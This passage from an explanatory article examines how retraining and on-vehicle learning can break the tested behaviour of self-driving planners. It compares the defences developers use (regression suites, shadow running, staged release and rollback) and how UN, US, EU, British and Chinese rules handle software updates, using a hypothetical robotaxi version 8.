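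Freezing the original weights did not by itself preserve the tested behaviour. The adapters added to Diffusion Planner amounted to only 0.61% of its parameters, yet the planner failed 28 of the 48 scenarios it used to pass. Reversing the order of the groups raised the same method's score from 0.318 to 0.776.

The two small gains in the table are within the margin of error. They disappeared on a larger set of 720 scenarios, where every updated planner the team tested scored below the deployed one. Training on all seven groups together recovered much of the loss, but the resulting planner still did not beat the deployed version in closed loop.

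Whether an update looks better or worse than the deployed version can depend on the test. The updated PlanTF's planned paths were closer to the human driver's than the deployed version's in 6 of 12 runs, but its closed-loop driving was worse in all 12. A standard measure of forgetting also did not detect this decline, because it compares the final planner with the planner just after it learned each group, when PlanTF was already driving worse than the deployed version. Li and colleagues therefore want developers to compare every update with the deployed version.

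These planners are small, and the experiment only simulates a stream of new data by sorting old records into groups. A company can keep far more of its old data and mix it with the new, which should reduce forgetting. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often commercial updates go wrong, but they show that training a planner on more real driving data can make it worse.

### A better average with new failures

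An update can break old behaviour and still be an improvement overall. Suppose a car fails in 1.0% of cases. An update fixes 0.7% and breaks 0.5%, so the new failure rate is 1.0 − 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.8%. In 100,000 cases, that looks like this:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Old failures | 1,000 | 300 |
| New failures | 0 | 500 |
| All failures | 1,000 | 800 |

Failures have fallen by a fifth, but five out of eight now occur in cases the car used to handle. The company may have responded to the old failures by closing certain streets on the map or training its remote agents, but it has done neither for the new ones. The new failures may also be more serious. If each does twice as much harm as an old one, total harm rises from 1,000 units to 1,300 despite the lower failure rate.

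To see what an update changed, engineers have to run both versions on the same cases and count the changes in each direction. For example, the old version might fail 100 of 10,000 cases and the new version 80. If the two versions were tested on different cases, that difference could be chance. By comparing results on the same cases, engineers can see that the update fixed 70 failures and introduced 50 new ones, and they can examine those 50 scenes.

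The same thing can happen on a small scale. In the table of test results, Diffusion Planner with replay passed one more scenario than the deployed version, but failed one that the deployed version had passed.

### Four ways to drift from the tested version

A car's configuration can move away from the approved one through retraining, through learning on the road, or when its operator changes its maps or settings. Even if the configuration stays the same, the evidence supporting it can go out of date as the world changes.

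| Route | What changes | Use in commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on fleet data | The weights, in a new release | Waymo describes it; releases go to many cars |
| Learning on the vehicle | The weights of one car, while it drives | No public sign of it at Waymo or Tesla |
| Maps and settings | Where the car drives and which functions are on | Waymo and Tesla have both done it |
| A changing world | Roads, vehicles and habits around the car | Affects every car |

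The recall filings suggest that the cars' software changes through fleet-wide releases rather than through each car learning on its own. Waymo identified the 3,067 cars it recalled by the dates of their software, estimated that all of them had the defect, and repaired them with the same update. Tesla identified the 11,728 cars it recalled by a firmware number. A version number would be much less useful for identifying affected cars if each car had been changing its own weights. The filings don't expressly rule out individual learning, but they don't describe any, and there is no reason to assume it.

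Regulators depend on version numbers in the same way. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the software version before and after each relevant change, which cars received the change and whether Waymo had withdrawn the old version. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate failures per encounter. Outsiders rarely see such answers. In the public copy of Waymo's reply to a separate inquiry about school zones, the answer on software changes is blank.

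Changes to maps and settings are quick, and companies often make them first. According to NHTSA, Waymo's interim remedy for flooded roads was to tighten weather limits and update the maps. The company has also restricted freeway driving more than once while working on repairs. Such a restriction usually makes the car safer, but it can move trips onto surface streets, where the car will meet more school buses and pedestrians.

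A company can also change how it runs the service without changing the car. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy that advises developers on safety cases, recommends documenting how the service operates, including what remote agents do and how the service will grow, so that operational changes also prompt a review of the safety case. For example, if the number of cars per agent doubles, an earlier claim about how quickly help arrives may no longer be true.

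Road conditions change, for example with the school calendar. Austin's term began on 19 August 2025, one day before the date of Waymo's faulty release. Any driving Waymo did there during the summer holidays would have included few stopping school buses, so it would have been poor preparation for term time. Other changes follow no schedule, such as when a new kind of delivery robot appears or a police force adopts a new hand signal.

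### Cars that would learn as they drive

Researchers are working on software that learns during a drive because it could help in conditions that the training data lacked. In fog, for example, the car could adapt immediately instead of waiting for the next software release. This is difficult because nobody is there to give the software the right answers, so it has to improve using signals it can calculate itself.

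Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, combine two such signals. One is the entropy of the perception output, which measures how undecided it is. For a yes-or-no output with probability q, the entropy is:

−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

The entropy is 0.67 at q = 0.6 and 0.20 at q = 0.95, so training to lower it makes the network more decisive. This can also make the network more confident in a wrong answer, such as the label on the fallen sofa. The other signal therefore checks planning by comparing the position the model predicted a moment ago with the car's actual position now.

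The method adjusts an average of 0.11% of the model's weights in each update, which takes about 20 milliseconds. A car at 54 km/h travels 30 centimetres in that time. The method keeps the adjusted weights close to a running average of recent weights and discards any change that does not improve the result of the position check.

The team tested it on recorded drives with added fog, altered brightness or noise. On average, it recovered 36.4% of the lost accuracy in the planned path and reversed 30.0% of the increase in collisions. For example, if fog doubled the path error from 1 metre to 2, a 36.4% recovery would reduce it to 1.64 metres. On another benchmark, it recovered only 9.3% of the loss in overall score.

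These results are encouraging for short periods of bad visibility, but they do not show that a car could safely learn all day. The researchers reset the weights after each scene or sample, so small errors had little time to build up. The limit on each change also moves with the running average, and nothing ties the weights to their original values. Over a long drive, many small changes could take the weights far from the tested version.

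Fang and colleagues also used recordings in which the model did not control the car, so the position check compared the model's plan with somebody else's driving. When the model drives, the car's position mostly results from the model's own plan. If the model plans to drift towards the kerb and the car does so, the prediction matches the car's position, and the check probably detects nothing wrong.

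*Expand-and-Prune* (2026) adapts the set of candidate paths during the drive without changing the planner's learned weights. That would be easier to fit into a safety case, because engineers could test one fixed procedure and every car would start each trip with the same weights. Engineers would still have to test how the procedure behaves in unfamiliar scenes.

### What each defence misses

**A regression suite** is a collection of recorded or simulated cases that developers run on every new version. It is the best protection against the return of a known fault, because developers can turn each failure on the road into a new test. But it covers only the cases they have included and the outcomes they thought to check. If engineers keep adjusting the planner until it passes, the suite becomes part of the training, and a pass is then weaker evidence that the planner will handle other scenes.

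Developers must also decide what counts as passing. Accepting any update with a better average lets in new failures, but if developers reject every update that fails even one test the previous version passed, they may never release one, and the old failures will stay on the road. A workable compromise is to forbid new failures in the most dangerous cases, such as passing a school bus, and to have someone review each new failure in the other cases.

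In **shadow running**, the new version runs in the car without controlling it, and engineers compare its decisions with those of the version that is driving. This tests the new version in real traffic at no risk to anyone. It could have exposed the school-bus fault, because the new version would have planned to move off while the old one waited. But somebody would have had to notice that disagreement among many others. If two versions disagree once every ten miles, a fleet that drives two million miles a week will produce 200,000 disagreements a week, nearly all of them harmless.

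Shadow running is also open-loop, meaning the new software doesn't control the car, so errors that build up over several seconds may not appear. A shadow test in July includes hardly any school buses, so it may miss changes in how the software responds to them.

**A staged release** sends the update to a few cars first, which limits the harm if it is bad but also limits the evidence. Waymo's 12 citations came over about seven weeks, roughly one per 1.2 million miles. If 5% of the fleet had tried the release for a week, those cars would have driven about 100,000 miles, with an 8% chance of even one citation. Most buses have no camera, so the real number of violations may have been higher. If it was five times as high, the chance of at least one violation during that week would still be only about 34%.

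The problem in Waymo's August release seems to have gone unnoticed in this way. The release is dated 20 August but did not reach the fleet broadly until mid-September, and the first known event came about a week after that. A longer first stage would have helped only if the cars in it had met enough school buses. Developers could instead base the length of each stage on encounters, for example by requiring cars to meet 1,000 stopped school buses before the next group gets the update.

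**Rollback** restores the previous version. Tesla showed how quickly this can work when a fault is obvious, but its rollback left some owners temporarily without automatic emergency braking. Rollback also brings back the old version's faults. In the worked example, it would remove the 500 new failures but restore the 700 that the update had fixed.

Waymo did not explain in its filing why it repaired the August release instead of withdrawing it. An older version may no longer suit the current maps or hardware, and the longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more later work a rollback would undo. A rollback also does not help when the fault appears because driving conditions have changed, since the older software would have to drive in the same new conditions.

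## What do the rules require when driving software changes?

In Europe, a company that retrains its cars' planner must work out whether the change affects the cars' approval, and if it does, an authority has to agree to the change. In the United States, the company can usually send the same update without asking permission, but is responsible if the cars prove defective. China requires permission before the update is sent. The first global rules for automated driving, adopted in June 2026, leave open how far a learned planner can change before its existing approval no longer covers it.

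### One update to follow

Suppose a company runs 1,000 robotaxis on version 7 of its software, and some of them have driven between cones into closed lanes. Engineers retrain the planner to produce version 8. The sensors, maps and operational design domain (ODD) stay the same. On 50,000 simulated cases, version 8 corrects 300 of version 7's failures and adds 40 new ones, several at left turns across traffic. The company wants to release version 8 on Friday.

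Under type approval, someone outside the company may have to review version 8 before it is released. The European Union (2024) defines type-approval as the procedure by which an authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component meets the relevant requirements. The manufacturer may then sell any number of cars that match the approved type. Under American self-certification, the manufacturer itself declares that its cars meet the safety standards, and the government steps in later if they turn out to be unsafe. Self-certification avoids the delay that approval can impose on a good repair, but it can let a bad update reach the public before any official has examined it.

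### How Regulation 156 handles an update

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* has been in force since January 2021 under the 1958 Agreement, a treaty under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Before a manufacturer can get a vehicle type approved under the regulation, an authority must audit the company's software update management system, the procedures it uses to plan, check and record updates. The certificate for this system lasts up to three years.

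For version 8, the company must identify which cars will receive the update, confirm that it suits their hardware and find out which other systems depend on the planner. It must also assess whether the update affects anything that an authority has approved, or adds or alters a function. The software company itemis points out that these requirements apply to updates by cable in a workshop as well as to those sent over the air. If the company behind version 8 concludes that the approval is unaffected, it records its reasons and can release the update on Friday. Otherwise it must notify the authority, which can accept the change, ask for more tests or require a new approval.

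The company therefore makes the first judgement itself. This works well enough for a brake controller, because engineers can compare its new stopping distance with the regulation's limit. A planner is harder to judge, because retraining may change every weight in the network while a description such as "chooses the car's path and speed" remains accurate.

Regulation 156 also introduced a software identification number, the RXSWIN, which an inspector can read from the car and compare with the approval documents. UL, a testing company, gives the example of steering, which Regulation 79 covers. The first part of the number is "RX79" and the second identifies the manufacturer's software. A car can have several such numbers, one for each regulation that its software helps it meet.

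The number does not always identify the exact software in a car, because the manufacturer has to change it only if an update leads to an extended or new approval. If the company decides that version 8 needs neither, cars with the old planner and cars with the new one can carry the same number. An investigator would then have to rely on the company's records, which must list the software versions that each number covers.

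If an update fails to install, the car must return to its previous software or go into a safe state. This protects against a half-installed update, but not against one that installs correctly and makes the car drive badly. The manufacturer must also tell the vehicle's user what an over-the-air update is for and which functions it changes. This is a real safeguard for privately owned cars, but less so for robotaxis, where the company is mostly informing itself.

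### The rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, a UN forum of vehicle regulators, adopted two regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as the first global regulations for such systems. Their technical requirements are the same, but there are two texts because there are two treaties.

UN Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 Agreement and provides for type approvals. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the Agreement's members object within six months of 30 July 2026, so it should take effect at the end of January 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

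Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States and China. The session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) show that 12 members voted for it, including both countries and the EU, and three abstained. It does not bind carmakers directly. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of it at home, and a member that decides it cannot must explain why in writing.

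Both texts contain few pass-or-fail tests for the car. They rely more on the company's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service, according to a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group and is quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). The table applies the main requirements to version 8. Its last column is an interpretation, since the rules are not yet in use.

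| Requirement | What the company must provide | What it could mean for version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Procedures for managing risk from development through to service, which an authority audits | The company needs a sound way to judge retrained models |
| Safety case | A description of the system, a safety concept, and claims backed by arguments and evidence, with an independent review | Claims that rest on version 7's results need fresh support |
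| Testing | Simulation, track tests and real roads, with proof that the simulator is credible | The 50,000 simulated cases count only if the simulator is realistic at left turns |
| Monitoring in service | Reports of serious occurrences, plus periodic reports | Faults that testing missed should show up here |

The authority may also run confirmatory tests of its own. For version 8, it would make sense to start with the left turns.

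The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supported adopting the January draft but objected to much of its wording. The draft requires a system to drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", and the Alliance complained that nobody has defined that driver in measurable terms. It also complained that the draft requires companies to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without specifying how many scenarios are enough. Both complaints are fair, and they matter more with every update. Without an agreed measure of the competent driver, the company and the authority can look at the same 40 new failures and disagree about whether version 8 still qualifies.

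Other objections are weaker. The draft requires a car to stay where it is after a collision unless a road safety agent directs it to move, and the Alliance objects that help may be slow to arrive. But Cruise's car in San Francisco injured a pedestrian a second time by moving too soon. The Alliance also wants to let companies use their own staff as reviewers, provided that they work separately from the developers. Waymo already has such reviewers, but they can miss anything that nobody at the company has imagined.

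The clearest principle on learning after approval comes from guidance that WP.29 adopted in 2024. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), software updates from AI functions should not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. The guidance is not binding, and its effect depends on how "significantly" is interpreted. Version 8 drives differently in a small share of cases, at least 340 of 50,000 (0.7%), but these include left turns across traffic.

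A car that changed its own weights while driving would fit these rules even less well, because Regulation 156 is written for updates that a manufacturer assesses before installing them.

The drafting group knows that it has left gaps. Before the vote it had identified further work for the period after June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and its mandate runs for another three years. Its timetable, as recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, sets January 2028 as the deadline for first drafts of amendments and January 2029 for final ones. A company that releases software every six weeks would send out about 17 more versions between the date Regulation 185 took effect and January 2029. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning rather than definitive validation of the technology.

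### The United States: release first, answer for it later

American law requires federal safety standards to be objective, and they mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lamps and windscreens. No standard specifies how a planner should treat a row of cones. Version 8 therefore does not change the manufacturer's certification. The company can release it on Friday without telling NHTSA or repeating any particular test.

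Its legal duties change if version 7 had a safety defect. Once a company determines that a defect exists, it has five working days to report it to NHTSA, and it must provide a free remedy. These duties apply wherever the repair takes place, so an over-the-air update can be a recall remedy. A company must file even if it has already repaired every car, which is why several of Waymo's recalls appeared after the new software was on the road.

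A company can install a remedy without NHTSA's prior approval. The agency can demand records, order a recall if the company refuses one, and investigate whether a repair worked, as it is now doing with Waymo's school-bus software. The company can contest a recall order in court. These steps take time, and none of them prevents the company from releasing new software in the meantime.

The rules also leave the company to decide whether a software update requires a recall. Every retrained planner corrects some old failures, and no company could file a recall for each one. A recall is required if the old behaviour posed an unreasonable risk to safety. The company has a reason to conclude that it didn't, because a recall is public, unlike an ordinary update.

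States control who may operate driverless cars on their roads. California ties each permit to an operational design domain, and a company needs the state's approval before widening that domain. A retrained planner that stays within the domain generally needs no new permit. But California can restrict a permit quickly, as it did when it banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026. A 2025 Texas law also requires companies to get state authorisation for commercial driverless service. In practice, a state can take version 8 off its roads sooner than the federal government can.

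Federal rules are developing slowly. NHTSA is revising its voluntary guidance and will take comments until at least July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a paper the agency gave the UN drafting group. Possible chapters include safety cases, work zones and improvements after deployment. In January 2025 the agency proposed a voluntary national programme for automated vehicles, known as AV STEP. NHTSA conceded in the proposal, as quoted by the Alliance, that the "data, methods, and metrics" for performance standards did not yet exist. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) examined how 81 existing standards apply to new vehicle designs. That work helps companies that want to build cars without steering wheels, but it has little bearing on a retrained planner.

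In Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, as introduced, would require companies to have a safety case. Senator Markey's Stay in Your Lane Act would make them define an operational design domain and keep their cars inside it. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 would have to be reintroduced.

The global regulation could push American law towards safety cases too, but the Alliance opposes checking them before deployment, which is the part that would affect version 8 most. It argues that such checks amount to type approval, which NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the staff to carry out. It would accept a rule that requires companies to keep the documents and lets NHTSA audit them. The AAMVA (2026), the association of state and provincial vehicle administrators, supports the draft's emphasis on performance rather than prescriptive rules.

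### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union has made Regulation 156 part of its type-approval requirements. It also has separate rules for driverless systems in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which it has since amended. According to the preamble, these rules require a safety management system and documents showing that the driverless system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime.

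When anything in the approval file changes, the manufacturer must inform the national authority that granted the approval. If the change needs no new tests or inspections, the authority can revise the file. Otherwise, it has to extend the approval. Version 8 would probably need an extension, because the test results in the file describe another planner. A company could still argue that its approved procedures cover retraining.

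End-to-end models face a further difficulty in Europe because some older driver-assistance rules set fixed limits on particular manoeuvres, and developers cannot always guarantee that a single trained network will keep to them. EU law lets a national authority provisionally approve technology that does not fit existing rules. The approval is valid at first only in that country, while the Commission decides whether to authorise it more widely.

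In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* sets out how the approval authority applies Regulation 156. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government also authorises a car as self-driving, and a named company is responsible for how it drives for as long as the authorisation lasts. Ministers can change, suspend or withdraw that authorisation. The Act leaves the details, including much of what happens after an update, to later regulations, and the government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

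China has the strictest rule of the four. Since 2021 its industry ministry has barred carmakers from adding or updating automated driving functions over the air without approval. Companies must also file their over-the-air updates with the ministry. In 2025 the ministry and the market regulator told carmakers not to use updates to conceal defects, and an update that removes a defect counts as a recall. A mandatory standard for software updates, similar to Regulation 156, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026.

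China is also preparing a mandatory national standard for automated driving systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its delegate told the UN working party in January 2026 that the national rules build on the global draft and add more detailed provisions. More detail could make it easier to tell whether version 8 of the software still complies, but it could also lock in requirements that suit today's designs.

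| | Who must hear about version 8 before release | What must be tested again | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The approval authority, if the approval file changes | Whatever the authority needs for an extension | The approval authority, before or after release |
| United States | Usually nobody | The company decides | NHTSA after release, through a recall; a state, through its permit |
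| Britain | The approval authority, if the approval is affected | Whatever the authority asks for; further rules are still to come | The approval authority; ministers, by suspending the authorisation |
| China | The industry ministry | Whatever the ministry requires | The ministry, before release; the market regulator, through a recall |

### Would waiting make the cars safer?

The case for fast updates is strong when the old software is known to be dangerous. Suppose version 7 sends cars into closed lanes three times a week and an approval takes eight weeks. Waiting for approval would mean 24 more entries. Suppose version 8 fixes this problem but has a 10% chance of containing a new fault, which would cause three equally serious incidents a week for eight weeks before anyone corrected it. Releasing it at once would cause an expected 2.4 incidents. Even if the reviewers were certain to find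 the fault, waiting would be better only if each new incident were more than ten times as harmful as an old one.

That comparison leaves out a third choice, which is to keep the cars off freeways while somebody checks version 8. The company would lose trips and passengers but prevent most of the entries. Waymo has repeatedly kept its cars off freeways as an interim remedy. Its practice suggests a sensible rule that lets a company narrow its operating limits at once but makes it wait before changing how the cars drive. The rule would not suit every fault. For example, a company can't easily avoid every street where a school bus might stop, although it could keep its cars off the road during school runs.

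Slow approval can also make updates riskier. A company that releases every six weeks sends out nearly nine versions a year. If each review took three months and the company had to finish one before starting the next, it could release only four, so each would contain about twice as many changes. Reviewers would find it harder to work out which change had caused a new failure. The Alliance also says that extensive documentation can freeze specifications and slow the development that safer software depends on.

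It also argues that no government has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the global rules expect. Supporters of stricter oversight have reported a similar shortage. A proposal for a UN working group on AI, in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, warned that approval authorities and the testing bodies they use lack a frame of reference for auditing how companies develop AI. This shortage is a good reason to doubt that an eight-week review would find version 8's worst fault. The company's own verdict may also be wrong, since earlier updates have broken behaviour that their developers had not meant to change.

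### Agreeing on changes in advance

As a compromise, the company and the authority can agree at the first approval which later changes won't need a new one. For the imagined robotaxis, the agreement could allow retrained weights as long as the sensors, the network's design and the operational design domain stay the same. Each new version would have to pass a fixed set of tests, with no new failures in scenes with pedestrians or school buses and no more than ten in other scenes. Version 8, with 40 new failures, would need a full review. A later version with six minor ones could go out on Friday, with a notice to the authority.

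Since the end of 2022, American law has let makers of medical devices agree planned changes with the regulator in advance. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider set them out at the first assessment. The Act leaves most requirements for type-approved cars to vehicle law, so this provision does not determine how changes to a robotaxi are treated.

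The Netherlands wants to go further, and in October 2026 it proposed an "AI Management System" to the UN group on AI, according to the GlobalAutoRegs summary. Authorities would audit how a company handles its data, develops and tests its models, controls changes and monitors cars in service, but would not need to re-approve each model update. This would suit a company that retrains often, but it assumes that a good process produces a good planner. The audit of Waymo's remote assistance did not prevent the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin.

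Carmakers support part of the compromise. The Alliance asks for a practical way to change an operational design domain without "full recertification for incremental adjustments". But it opposes review before the first deployment, and without that review carmakers would have no authority to make the agreement with. Its request also concerns the riskier kind of change, because a small extension to a service area can bring in snow, trams or a new style of road closure.

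Opposition to agreements made in advance has been less direct. The 2024 guidance would have certification resume after any significant change. At the October meeting on automated driving, Japan raised concerns about end-to-end models whose decisions are hard to interpret and whose behaviour is hard to reproduce, and proposed that the group consider requirements specific to them. Japan did not reject such agreements, but its concerns apply to them, because engineers who cannot explain why version 8 fails at left turns will struggle to promise that version 9 won't.

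To protect anyone, such an agreement would have to set limits on measured behaviour. If it described changes by their purpose, such as "better handling of cones", it would miss the failures at left turns. It would also have to compare each version with the one the authority approved. If each release could be 2% worse than the last on some measure, nine releases in a year could make the cars about 20% worse on that measure without breaking the rule.

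Fixed tests would still miss some faults, especially in rare situations. The authority therefore needs reports from the road of how often cars encounter these situations, as well as how often they fail. It also needs the power to suspend the agreement when the reports show a fault. Each new version would then need approval again until the company had explained the fault.
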